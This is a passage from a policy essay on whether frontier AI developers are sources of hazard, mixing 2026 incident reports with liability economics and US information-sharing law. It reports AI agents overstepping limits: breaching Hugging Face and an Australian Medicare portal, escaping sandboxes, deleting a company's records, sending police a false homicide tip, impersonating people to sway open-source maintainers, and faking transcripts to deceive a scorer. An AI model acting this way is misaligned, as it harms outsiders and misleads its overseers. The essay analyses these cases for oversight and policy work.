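On either account, harming Hugging Face was never the aim. Outsiders can therefore suffer without having done anything to attract an attacker, just because an agent expects to find something useful on their computers.

OpenAI's findings about its own conduct matter more to whether the company was a source of hazard. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI restarted the tests after repairs. It already had a system for monitoring the agents' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimated that the current version of this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company also found that its models were over 100 times less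 likely to compromise infrastructure on the same test when run with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT.

The METR inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of how far the consequences reached. OpenAI set the dates it covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the early warnings and most of the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Its scope also excluded the extent of the security damage and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR said that any important removals were noted in the text. METR also acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

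Some of the agents also falsified parts of the record. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, METR found that an agent had run one command but made it look as if it had run another. These were small trials meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. But investigators depend on such records, and METR could not rule out that it had missed more careful falsifications.

### Other incidents at OpenAI

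A month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It reached public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds data about the country's public health insurance, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that the agent was working on a health research task. Such break-ins are therefore not confined to hacking tests.

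The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted Prime Minister Anthony Albanese saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by how slowly the company had disclosed the breach.

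By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The total is hard to interpret because a company that searches its records more thoroughly will find more cases. But the cases do show that the July break-in was not an isolated fault in one test.

OpenAI tightened its controls after July, with stricter isolation and wider monitoring. In September a research model still gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It now trains its frontier models without any live internet connection. A pause like this delays the company in a competitive market, which is evidence that these failures hurt developers too. But OpenAI paused after the model had gained access, and it alone decided when to resume.

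### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. A week later it reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. All three incidents happened during hacking exercises built by an outside contractor, Irregular. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

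In the most serious case in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of its data. In another case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything.

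These incidents were rare, involving six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in records that its search had missed, and then searched about 481 million records without finding another case as serious. Even a low rate produces incidents when a company runs agents hundreds of thousands of times, and none of the outsiders had agreed to take part.

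Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' behavior, but it withdrew that claim in September. After studying the records more closely, it concluded that its models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had recklessly continued their tasks. It had also learned that the model in the mistaken-identity case had deleted some of the company's records. When researchers recreated parts of these situations, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict real-world behavior.

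Whether the model or the test environment was at fault makes little difference to the three roles, because either way nobody attacked Anthropic and its product harmed strangers. The involvement of a contractor, Irregular, does complicate the question of who was responsible. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, also linked Irregular's test environments to a disclosure by Meta and an incident involving OpenAI, so a weakness at one small supplier may have exposed outsiders to several developers' models.

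Anthropic disclosed further cases on October 9. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had been inventing and carrying out sample tasks on random web pages when it came across a police form for tips about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. On July 18 it submitted a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police system flagged the message as spam and nobody investigated it, but the department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." Claude models had also filed visa forms, as Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reported, and had exploited flaws in outside servers. Sending a false tip takes no special skill, so a developer's operations can cause harm even if the model isn't unusually capable, as long as it is active where it can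 affect other people.

### Whether these are only accidents of testing

Someone could object that nearly all of these events happened in tests, often with safeguards switched off, and that better test environments would prevent them. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. On this view, developers have a laboratory safety problem that they can fix and, after the embarrassments of 2026, have strong reason to fix.

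The public versions of the models do appear much safer. But developers have to test models without safeguards to find out what the models can do, so they regularly create the dangerous condition. A chemical plant that leaks only during maintenance is still a source of hazard, since it cannot run without maintenance. Developers also had some warning. In April 2026, Anthropic instructed an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to try to escape from a restricted environment. It succeeded and posted details of its actions online, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

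Developers do not run every test. The British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, in a test where the institute had allowed internet access and disabled the developers' filters. In the worst episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the real people who maintain a piece of open-source software. It failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. ComplexDiscovery pointed out that no model escaped in that test, because the agents already had internet access. The danger came from a developer's product, but also from how the institute ran the test.

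The stronger objection is that the damage was limited. Nobody died in any of these incidents, and ordinary criminals steal far more data every week. An investigator who worked on the METR report, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one, but that is a forecast about more capable models. So far, the incidents show that a developer's operations can harm outsiders with no attacker involved, and that the developer may find out late or not at all.

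### Mythos and the danger of misuse

The evidence that models could be misused comes more from their capabilities than from recorded misuse. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, and that the ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. If so, developers cannot easily leave out the dangerous skill while keeping the useful ones.

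Anthropic judged the model too risky for general release and gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its model as extraordinarily powerful, and the restricted release makes such claims harder to check. But the Hugging Face attack in July gives some independent support for its assessment, because agents running on a competitor's model found and combined several previously unknown flaws in real systems without human guidance.

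Finding an unknown flaw in well-tested software used to take a skilled person weeks or months, and the shortage of such people limited how many serious attacks anyone could mount. A model that does the work cheaply removes that limit. A criminal group could search many programs at once or attack small organizations that were never worth an expert's time. Hugging Face observed after its own case that AI tools lower the cost of long, multi-stage attacks. The July agents were trying to pass a test, but a criminal could give similar agents the goal of robbing the company.

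Anthropic has also reported some direct evidence of misuse. In November 2025 it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. In February 2026 it disclosed that in some tests two of its models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had knowingly helped "in small ways" with work toward chemical weapons, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Small help in a test falls far short of producing a weapon, but it shows that a model can fail to refuse even when its developer has trained it to.

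### The criminal in between

When someone uses a model to rob a hospital, the robber is to blame. Criminals also use kitchen knives, cars and ordinary computers, but few people would call the makers sources of hazard. If supplying a useful tool is enough to make a company a source of hazard, the term covers almost every manufacturer and is of little use to regulators.

But the robber's guilt does not rule out blaming a supplier who made the crime easier. The supplier's responsibility depends on how much the product adds to the criminal's abilities and whether the supplier could reasonably reduce the danger. A knife adds little that a criminal could not find elsewhere, but a model that finds unknown flaws in operating systems may give an unskilled criminal abilities that only a few experts had before.

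AI developers also have more control than most suppliers. A hardware store has no control over a crowbar once it is sold, but a developer that runs its model on its own computers can still refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes automated filters that check what goes into its public models, and after the July incidents the company asked outside testers who use models with weaker filters to commit to a set of safety practices. A developer that runs its own model is closer to a locksmith than to a tool shop because it does the work itself, and we expect locksmiths to ask whose door they are opening.

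Under this reasoning, the developer contributes to the harm, but the criminal is still the main cause. The argument is weaker when the developer could not have recognized the purpose of a request. Code that tests a company's defenses can look identical to code that attacks them, and a criminal can split a job into requests that each look innocent.

### How much danger one developer adds

A harder objection is that the danger would exist without the developer. Soon after the Mythos announcement, the security company AISLE gave small open models, which anyone can download and run, the relevant pieces of code for several flaws that Anthropic had publicized. The models detected much of what Mythos had found. If criminals can already get similar help for free, restricting one company's model protects nobody, and calling that company a source of the danger exaggerates its role.

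The test doesn't suggest that small models match Mythos, because someone had already found the flaws and picked out the relevant code. Recognizing a flaw in a selected passage is easier than finding one in real use, where a model has to search through millions of lines, decide which of many suspicious passages matter, and work out how to exploit them. The result does suggest that small models could be useful to attackers who organize the search well.

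The gap is also likely to close. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon have capabilities comparable to those of the agents in the July attack. The main effect of a single release is then to make harm start earlier. Suppose that attackers using a newly released model would cause $10 million of harm a month, and that an equally capable open model would appear six months later regardless. The release adds about $60 million of harm, because the harm after those six months would have happened anyway.

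In general, the harm a release adds is the harm per month multiplied by the number of months by which it brings the ability forward. The number of months is small when competitors are close behind. But it depends partly on the leading developers, because others copy their methods and train on their models' answers. American agencies have accused several Chinese companies of doing this, including some that publish open models. A developer that builds a dangerous ability first may therefore speed up the arrival of an open model with the same ability, which later makes the developer's own contribution look small.

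Each of five companies might correctly say that withholding its model would change little because the other four would go ahead, yet together the five have still created the danger. The objection is a good reason not to attribute the whole risk of misuse to one company, but it does not justify treating the industry as a bystander. For the same reason, a rule that binds a single developer would achieve much less than one that covers them all.

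### Project Glasswing and the case for partnership

The skill that makes Mythos dangerous also makes it valuable to people who defend software. Anthropic therefore built its restricted release around these defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. It gave access to large technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the security company CrowdStrike, to the bank JPMorgan Chase, and to the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also received access. They would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

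In the example above, the developer could give its model only to defenders for the six months before the open model arrives. This would avoid the $60 million of harm that an immediate public release would have added. If the defenders used that time to repair the flaws that would have allowed half of the later attacks, attackers with the open model would cause $5 million of harm a month rather than $10 million. The developer would therefore reduce the total danger, even though it built the dangerous model.

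The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute in Washington, has argued for partnership between government and AI developers. Glasswing illustrates the appeal of such a partnership. As with utilities, the government knows more about the attackers, while the developers have the models and the engineers who know how to use them. Developers might be slower to offer help if the government treated them mainly as suspects.

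Hugging Face's experience supports part of this. In July, an American developer's agents attacked the company. When its staff tried to analyze the attack with leading American commercial models, the developers' safeguards blocked them, because the analysis involved real attack code and the filters could not distinguish investigators from criminals. The company used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead. Giving trusted defenders access in advance might have solved the problem.

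Still, after a flaw is found, someone has to write a patch and everyone who uses the software has to install it. A large technology company may do this within days, but a hospital with old equipment and two IT staff may take months, and attackers can use the published patch to find the flaw. The organizations with access to Mythos were mostly among those best able to protect themselves. Glasswing also depended on Anthropic, which chose who received access and could have released the model to everyone.

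### Which evidence supports the word "source"

The case for calling developers a source of hazard is strongest when their own operations cause the harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without a criminal directing them, and OpenAI is the source of that harm even if an open model could have done the same. The benefits to defenders, however large, did not require anyone to break into a health insurance portal. California has sued OpenAI over the attack and European officials have made inquiries, but calling the company the source does not depend on a court finding it at fault.

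Misuse may well account for more of the total danger, because a capable model has many customers and some of them intend harm. A developer is one of several contributors to that danger, and its share depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is, how well it screens requests, and whether defenders get to use the model first. The evidence from 2026 establishes that frontier developers are sources of hazard as well as targets. It is weaker evidence of how large the hazard is, since the best-documented incidents did little damage and the most serious dangers are still forecasts.

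## How state protection can change a developer's incentives

A developer can be a source of hazard and still be careful. A developer that expected to pay for all the harm its models caused would have a financial reason to prevent that harm, and government help might not make it less careful. The case against relying on cooperative protection therefore depends on two further claims: that developers expect to pay for much less than the full harm, and that state protection can make this problem worse. Economists have worked out the theory behind both claims in some detail, but the evidence about AI companies is much more limited.

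### What a disaster would cost the developer

Suppose a developer spends *x* a year on safety and has a chance *p*(*x*) of causing a disaster that year, which falls as *x* rises. If the developer would pay *L* after a disaster, its expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)·*L*, and a company that cares only about money picks the *x* that minimizes this cost. Society bears the whole harm, *H*, so it does best at the *x* that minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)·*H*.

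The difference between *H* and *L* is an externality, like the one that leads a utility to buy too little security. If *L* is a quarter of *H*, the developer will spend a dollar on safety only if it prevents at least four dollars of expected harm.

*L* can fall short of *H* because the developer runs out of money. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a person with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and will therefore take too little care. Such people will also take up too many dangerous activities. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm, because it could lose no more than $100 million.

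Whether AI companies could pay for a disaster they caused depends on its size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that much, but many AI startups could not. On the figures available in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to ask their investors for more money. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes that inability to pay is not the industry's main problem.

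But some of the disasters people worry about would cost far more than $20 billion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) compares them with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any AI company could pay.

### Failed lawsuits and legal shields

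Even a rich developer pays nothing if its victims cannot win in court. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that harm from AI may be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Much of it falls on people who never dealt with the developer. A lawsuit may also cost more than the victim could recover. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem for people who use AI for legal help, and adds that the providers' contracts often limit what customers can claim. If an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computers, the stranger has signed no such contract but still has to pay for a lawyer.

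Victims who sue usually have to prove negligence. According to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*, this means showing that the developer failed to take an established precaution that would have prevented the injury. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have built its model at all. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that they could not have foreseen what an autonomous agent would do. They might also argue that a user who tricked the model into ignoring its rules broke the chain of causation. The paper argues that this second defense should succeed only when the trick was sophisticated.

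Legislators can also rule out some lawsuits. Since 2005, a federal law has protected gun makers from liability for crimes people commit with their products. Another federal law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident. Lawmakers in Illinois have considered a liability shield for AI developers.

### A worked example

Suppose a disaster would do $2,000 billion of harm, and the developer responsible would lose all $500 billion of its assets. The developer can choose between three levels of safety spending. All figures here are invented.

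| Safety spending per year | Annual chance of disaster | Expected yearly cost to society | Expected yearly cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1% | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.5% | $12 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $6 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion | $7 billion |

The costs include the safety spending itself. With $2 billion of safety spending, for example, society's cost is $2 billion plus 0.5 percent of $2,000 billion, or $12 billion, while the developer's is $2 billion plus 0.5 percent of $500 billion, or $4.5 billion.

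Society would want the developer to spend $6 billion on safety, but the developer stops at $2 billion. The extra $4 billion would prevent $6 billion of expected harm a year but save the developer only $1.5 billion. The developer spends the first $2 billion, which halves the risk, purely out of self-interest.

If the developer had less than $400 billion to lose, it would spend nothing on safety, because the $2 billion would no longer pay for itself. Uncertain lawsuits have the same effect as smaller assets. If victims had only a 70 percent chance of winning, the developer would expect to lose $350 billion after a disaster, and it would again spend nothing.

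The legal rule matters too. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, and this developer would spend $6 billion only if its assets exceeded about $1,333 billion. Under a negligence rule that excused any developer who spent $6 billion, assets of just over $800 billion would be enough, because the spending would remove the liability entirely rather than just make it less likely. Shavell proved a general version of this result. The result depends on courts requiring the right amount of care, however, and a court that considers only established precautions may require too little in a field where those precautions don't work very well.

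### Paying to guard a riskier model

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. The usual example is a driver who becomes less careful after buying insurance. A government can create moral hazard by paying for a developer's security, even if it only intends to keep out thieves.

Suppose the same developer could build a further model that would earn $6 billion a year after safety spending but add a 0.5 percent annual chance of the $2,000 billion disaster. Foreign spies would want the model so much that the developer could not sell it without spending another $4 billion a year on guarding it. The developer's expected liability is $2.5 billion a year, so it would lose $0.5 billion a year on the model (6 − 4 − 2.5 = −0.5) and decides not to build it.

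If the state pays for the guarding, the developer makes $3.5 billion a year (6 − 2.5) and goes ahead. But taxpayers now spend the $4 billion, and the expected harm is $10 billion, so society as a whole loses $8 billion a year (6 − 4 − 10).

In this example, the state's help affected whether the developer built the model. Everyone took the proper precautions, so an inspector who checked only how carefully the company ran the model would find nothing wrong.

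The loss would disappear if the model brought other people more than $8 billion a year in benefits that the developer could not charge for. That is quite possible, since a model may be worth far more to hospitals or software defenders than they pay for it.

The guarding might also remove much of the danger. If it cut the risk from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent, society would break even. But the developer would then make $1.5 billion a year even if it paid for the guards itself, so it would not need the subsidy. More generally, because the developer bears only part of the harm, any model worth building for society is profitable for the developer without a subsidy, leaving aside benefits to others. A subsidy can therefore only change the decision on models that society would be better off without.

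The calculation is different for a model that already exists. Guarding it for $4 billion a year is worthwhile for society if this lowers the annual risk of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. A developer that counted only its own liability would want a reduction of 0.8 points, although it would also want to protect its trade secrets. The state therefore has reason to help, but a developer that gets help with today's model may expect it with the next one. One solution is for the state to guard the model and bill the developer. Existing models would then be safer, and the developer in the example would still have no reason to build the new one.

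### Rescue after a disaster

Governments also tend to help after disasters, and companies may come to count on this help. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". The most obvious form of help is a bailout of the company, but Trout also includes relief for victims, emergency services, and cheap loans or contracts that help an important industry recover. All of these can leave the public paying for harm that a company caused.

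In the worked example, suppose the developer's owners expect the government to step in after a disaster and let them keep $200 billion of their $500 billion. They then have only $300 billion to lose. Spending nothing on safety costs them an expected $3 billion a year, while spending $2 billion costs $3.5 billion in total, so they spend nothing. Even before the government pays anything, their expectation of protection doubles the annual chance of disaster to 1 percent and raises the expected cost to society from $12 billion to $20 billion.

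Trout argues that charity hazard requires both a disaster large enough to force the government to respond and an industry that the government feels it cannot let fail. Officials of both parties increasingly talk about AI as such an industry. Formally designating AI developers as critical infrastructure would presumably strengthen that impression, even if the designation promised no money.

However, a rescue might not follow. A public that had just suffered an AI disaster might demand harsh regulation instead, and the more a developer expects that, the less it can count on a bailout. Trout also looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible seemed to get quite limited charity, although they relied on the government's emergency response.

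### Racing between rivals

Competition could push safety spending down further. Friedman describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slow down but cannot trust its rivals to do so. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, on why he decided to stop holding back on AI and humanoid robots: "it's happening whether I do it or not."

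A race can discourage spending on safety even if developers have to pay for all the harm they do. Suppose two developers each face the full $2,000 billion liability and can somehow pay it. Each would prefer to spend $6 billion on safety, for an expected cost of $10 billion, rather than $2 billion, for an expected cost of $12 billion. But the extra testing delays a release, and a developer that delays alone loses $3 billion of profit to its rival, which is more than the $2 billion it saves.

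| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | $10 billion | $13 billion |
| **Developer hurries** | $9 billion | $12 billion |

The table shows the developer's expected cost. Hurrying is cheaper whatever the rival does, so both hurry and each expects to pay $12 billion, although each would expect to pay only $10 billion if they could agree to be careful.

Competition does not always have this effect. Customers dislike chatbots that make things up, so a company that fixes the problem can win business from its rivals. Trout expects competition to encourage this kind of safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result for businesses that build products on someone else's model. Several travel agencies might use the same chatbot and lose customers when it gives bad legal advice. In Tsoy's mathematical model, competition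 generally leads such businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The chatbot model's supplier may still invest too little, because the businesses keep part of the benefit of its safety work.

Tsoy covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes. Customers may never notice any benefit from a safeguard against a rare disaster. Trout therefore expects competition to reduce this kind of safety work, especially at startups that spend more than they earn. Their managers may worry more about falling behind and losing investors this year than about a disaster that probably won't happen during their tenure. If the annual risk is 0.5 percent, a manager who stays for four years has about a 98 percent chance of leaving before a disaster happens.

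As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading companies had rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, or run them only after releasing a model. OpenAI had also disbanded its team for controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 percent said that safety research should have a higher priority. This suggests that companies were neglecting the problem, but it doesn't show how much of the neglect was due to competition. OpenAI's September pause suggests that a company will sometimes slow down despite its rivals.

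State protection could worsen or ease the race between AI developers. If the government helped only the most capable developers, they would all have another reason to get ahead. If the help came with safety conditions that applied to every developer, they could all slow down without losing business to one another.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes a remedy called shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American states already do something similar with insurance companies. If an insurer fails, its customers can turn to a fund that the other insurers pay for.

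Suppose there are five developers like the one in the example, each with $500 billion. If one caused the disaster, it would lose everything and the other four would pay $375 billion each, so they would now have a strong interest in its safety spending. If the developer raised that spending from $2 billion to $6 billion, it would save the other four an expected $4.5 billion a year between them, at a net cost to itself of $2.5 billion. They could afford to pay it to be careful, or they could threaten to stop cooperating with it. Friedman also hopes that developers would agree on common standards and outside audits, and share safety tools, which now bring little profit to the company that invents them.

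The developer's own incentive hasn't changed, however. It still has only $500 billion to lose and will still spend only $2 billion if its rivals leave it alone. The proposal works only if rivals can see what is happening inside one another's companies and act on it. Developers guard their methods closely, and competitors who meet to agree on how fast to work may break antitrust law or use the meetings to keep prices up. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal but suggests an explicit exemption to make sure.

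Sharing the cost of damage can also create moral hazard, because a developer might take more risks if its rivals will pay part of it. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible company has lost everything. But Friedman also thinks it might be better to rescue a company that was, say, close to a breakthrough in safety. That exception would make developers somewhat less careful, since they might expect a rescue, and would give every developer a reason to claim that its research was too valuable to lose.

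The suggested measures of risk, computing power and revenue, are a problem too, because they reflect a developer's size more than its caution. A company that tripled its safety spending might owe as much as before. The plan also depends on ordinary liability law, as Friedman acknowledges, so if victims rarely win their cases, there will be few damages to share.

Trout doubts that making developers share the cost of a disaster would be enough, even if courts did their part. American nuclear operators have had to share the cost of large accidents since 1975, but they formed an effective body to police themselves only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Trout would prefer to make developers buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from an insurer they owned together, so that they paid for their risks every year instead of only after a disaster.

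Shavell showed that compulsory insurance leads companies to take the right amount of care if the insurer can see how careful they are and set prices accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured company has no financial reason to be careful. The state could instead let only rich companies build frontier models, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule can shut out companies whose work would have been worthwhile.

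Weil suggests charging developers for near misses. If a model did limited harm but could easily have caused a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer in the example leaves $1,500 billion of a disaster's damage unpaid. If there were 1,000 near misses for every disaster, courts could cover that amount by charging $1.5 billion for each. If there were only ten, they would have to charge $150 billion each time, for an event that might have done very little damage. Courts would also need a way to estimate how close each event came to disaster.

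### Developers who are mistaken about the risk

The developer described so far knows the risk and cares only about its own money. Many people in the industry would object that an AI catastrophe could kill developers and their families along with everyone else, so developers have strong reason to prevent one. If they go ahead with something dangerous, they are more likely to have misjudged the danger than to have accepted it for money.

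This objection has some merit, but a founder who shares a danger bears only part of it. A founder who accepts a small risk of dying in return for an enormous fortune imposes the same risk on millions of people who will get no such fortune. The founder may think the gamble worthwhile without wishing anyone harm.

Underestimating the risk can also do as much damage as indifference. Suppose the developer would pay for all $2,000 billion of harm but believes the risk is only a quarter of its true level. A quarter of the risk times $2,000 billion equals the true risk times $500 billion, so this developer makes the same choice as the judgment-proof one and spends $2 billion. If it believes the risk is a tenth of its true level, it spends nothing.

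Trout points out that startup founders tend to be unusually optimistic, and that the company willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Even if every developer wanted only to help humanity, a single overconfident company could release something harmful, and the chance of this grows with the number of companies. Companies can learn from accidents that happen often, but they may not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

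The remedies for mistakes are different, though. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society and suffers from the harm its product does. They find that charging the developer for the actual damage is not enough, because an optimist doesn't expect to pay much. They propose that a regulator decide whether a model can go straight to the public or must first go through a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to approve or withdraw the model.

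A developer that underestimates the risk also responds less to state protection. Suppose the developer of the further model thinks the risk is a tenth of what it is. It expects a liability of only $0.25 billion and a profit of $1.75 billion even after paying for the guards (6 − 4 − 0.25), so it would build the model without any help. Refusing to protect it would not stop it, but government experts might, by showing it that the risk was ten times higher than it thought. This reply therefore weakens the claim that protection makes developers reckless, but not the claim that developers left to themselves will take too little care.

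### Staff and reputation

Developers can lose more than a court can take from them. Their employees can quit, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Customers can leave, and investors can refuse to put in more money. These pressures may influence developers even after an incident too small for a court to award damages.

Employees have real power over AI companies. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned. But they used this power to keep him, not to demand more caution. Employees who own shares also benefit when the company grows, so their interests may be closer to the owners' than to the public's.

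Reputation works best where customers can judge the product. They can easily find out which chatbot makes the most mistakes, but they have little way of knowing which developer is best prepared for a catastrophe. If one did happen, people would probably stop trusting the whole industry. Much of the reputational damage from one company's carelessness would then fall on its rivals, and even careful ones could lose their customers.

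A very large disaster also brings back the problem of limited assets. Owners care about a company's future profits as well as the money it has today, which gives them a further reason to keep it in business. But if the $500 billion in the example is the company's full market value, it already includes the profits investors expect, so losing every customer could not cost the owners more than that.

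### Whether protection has made AI companies less careful

No study seems to have measured whether state protection has made any AI company less careful. Such a study would be difficult because much of the protection is new, the companies that receive it differ in many other ways, and safety spending is hard to separate from the cost of making a better product. A developer might also use the savings from free security help to fund more safety research.

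The evidence comes from other industries. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of companies taking less care when they could not pay for the harm, and one study that found compulsory insurance can help. These studies support the claim about limited assets but provide little evidence about state protection. The evidence on terrorism insurance is more relevant. The American government promises to cover part of insurers' losses after a major attack without charging them according to their risk, and researchers who compared this program with those of other rich countries found signs of moral hazard among the insurers.

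But protection doesn't always make people careless. Americans and Germans who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because people who worry about floods do both. An AI company run by worriers might behave the same way. And a rescue can affect executives' decisions beforehand only if they expect it, and nobody appears to have shown that AI executives do.

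## What cooperative measures do when the operator is the source

Some cooperative protection measures are better suited than others to a company that is itself dangerous. A warning about a foreign hacker is useful to any AI developer and to the people a theft might harm. Legal protection for a developer's reports is more complicated, because a report may describe what the developer did to someone else.

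### Two laws that protect shared information

Two laws in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2024) can protect what a company tells the federal government about a security problem. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects technical information about threats, such as traces of an intrusion, and about measures that block them. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects a wider range of information about the security of critical infrastructure, but only if the company submits it voluntarily with a written statement that it expects protection.

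For the 2002 law, President Bush had proposed only an exemption from public records requests. A House committee then added some of the other protections that industry representatives wanted, including a limit on the use of the information in lawsuits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

| | 2015 Act | 2002 Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Public records requests** | Officials must withhold the information | The Freedom of Information Act does not apply |
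| **Lawsuits** | Nobody can sue a company for sharing or receiving the information properly | Nobody can use a good-faith submission directly in a civil case without the company's consent |
| **Regulation** | Governments cannot use the information to regulate lawful activities, though it can inform cybersecurity rules | Officials cannot use the information for purposes outside the Act |
| **Crime** | Officials can use it against computer fraud, espionage and some other offenses | Officials can use it in any criminal investigation or prosecution |

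When a utility reports an intrusion, these limits do the public little harm. The report is mainly about the intruder, and customers know without it that the power went off. If they want to sue the utility over the blackout, they can look for evidence elsewhere.

Suppose instead that OpenAI had used the 2015 Act to give officials a full account of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The network addresses the agents used and the software flaws they exploited are the kind of detail the Act was meant to protect, and other companies could use them to check their own systems. But a full account would also include why the company restarted its tests after staff saw agents reaching the internet, and why it had not applied its monitoring system to them. Those facts concern OpenAI's management, so the Act probably does not protect them. It probably would not protect a finding that a model helps with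 chemical weapons either, since that has nothing to do with network security.

The 2002 Act might cover more, since a warning that a model can break into hospital networks arguably concerns the security of critical infrastructure. If the government designated AI developers as critical infrastructure, the developers could more easily argue that the Act also covers reports about their own systems. A victim then could not use such a report directly in court, and an official who leaked it could go to prison for up to a year.

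The victim could still use the same facts if they came from another source, because the Act does not restrict information obtained independently. But victims have to know that something happened before they can look for evidence. The first two organizations that Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had noticed nothing, and Australia learned of a June breach only in September. Secrecy therefore hurts outsiders more when the reporting company caused the harm. The 2015 Act does not solve this problem, because its section on lawsuits creates no duty to warn anyone, as PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §1505* shows.

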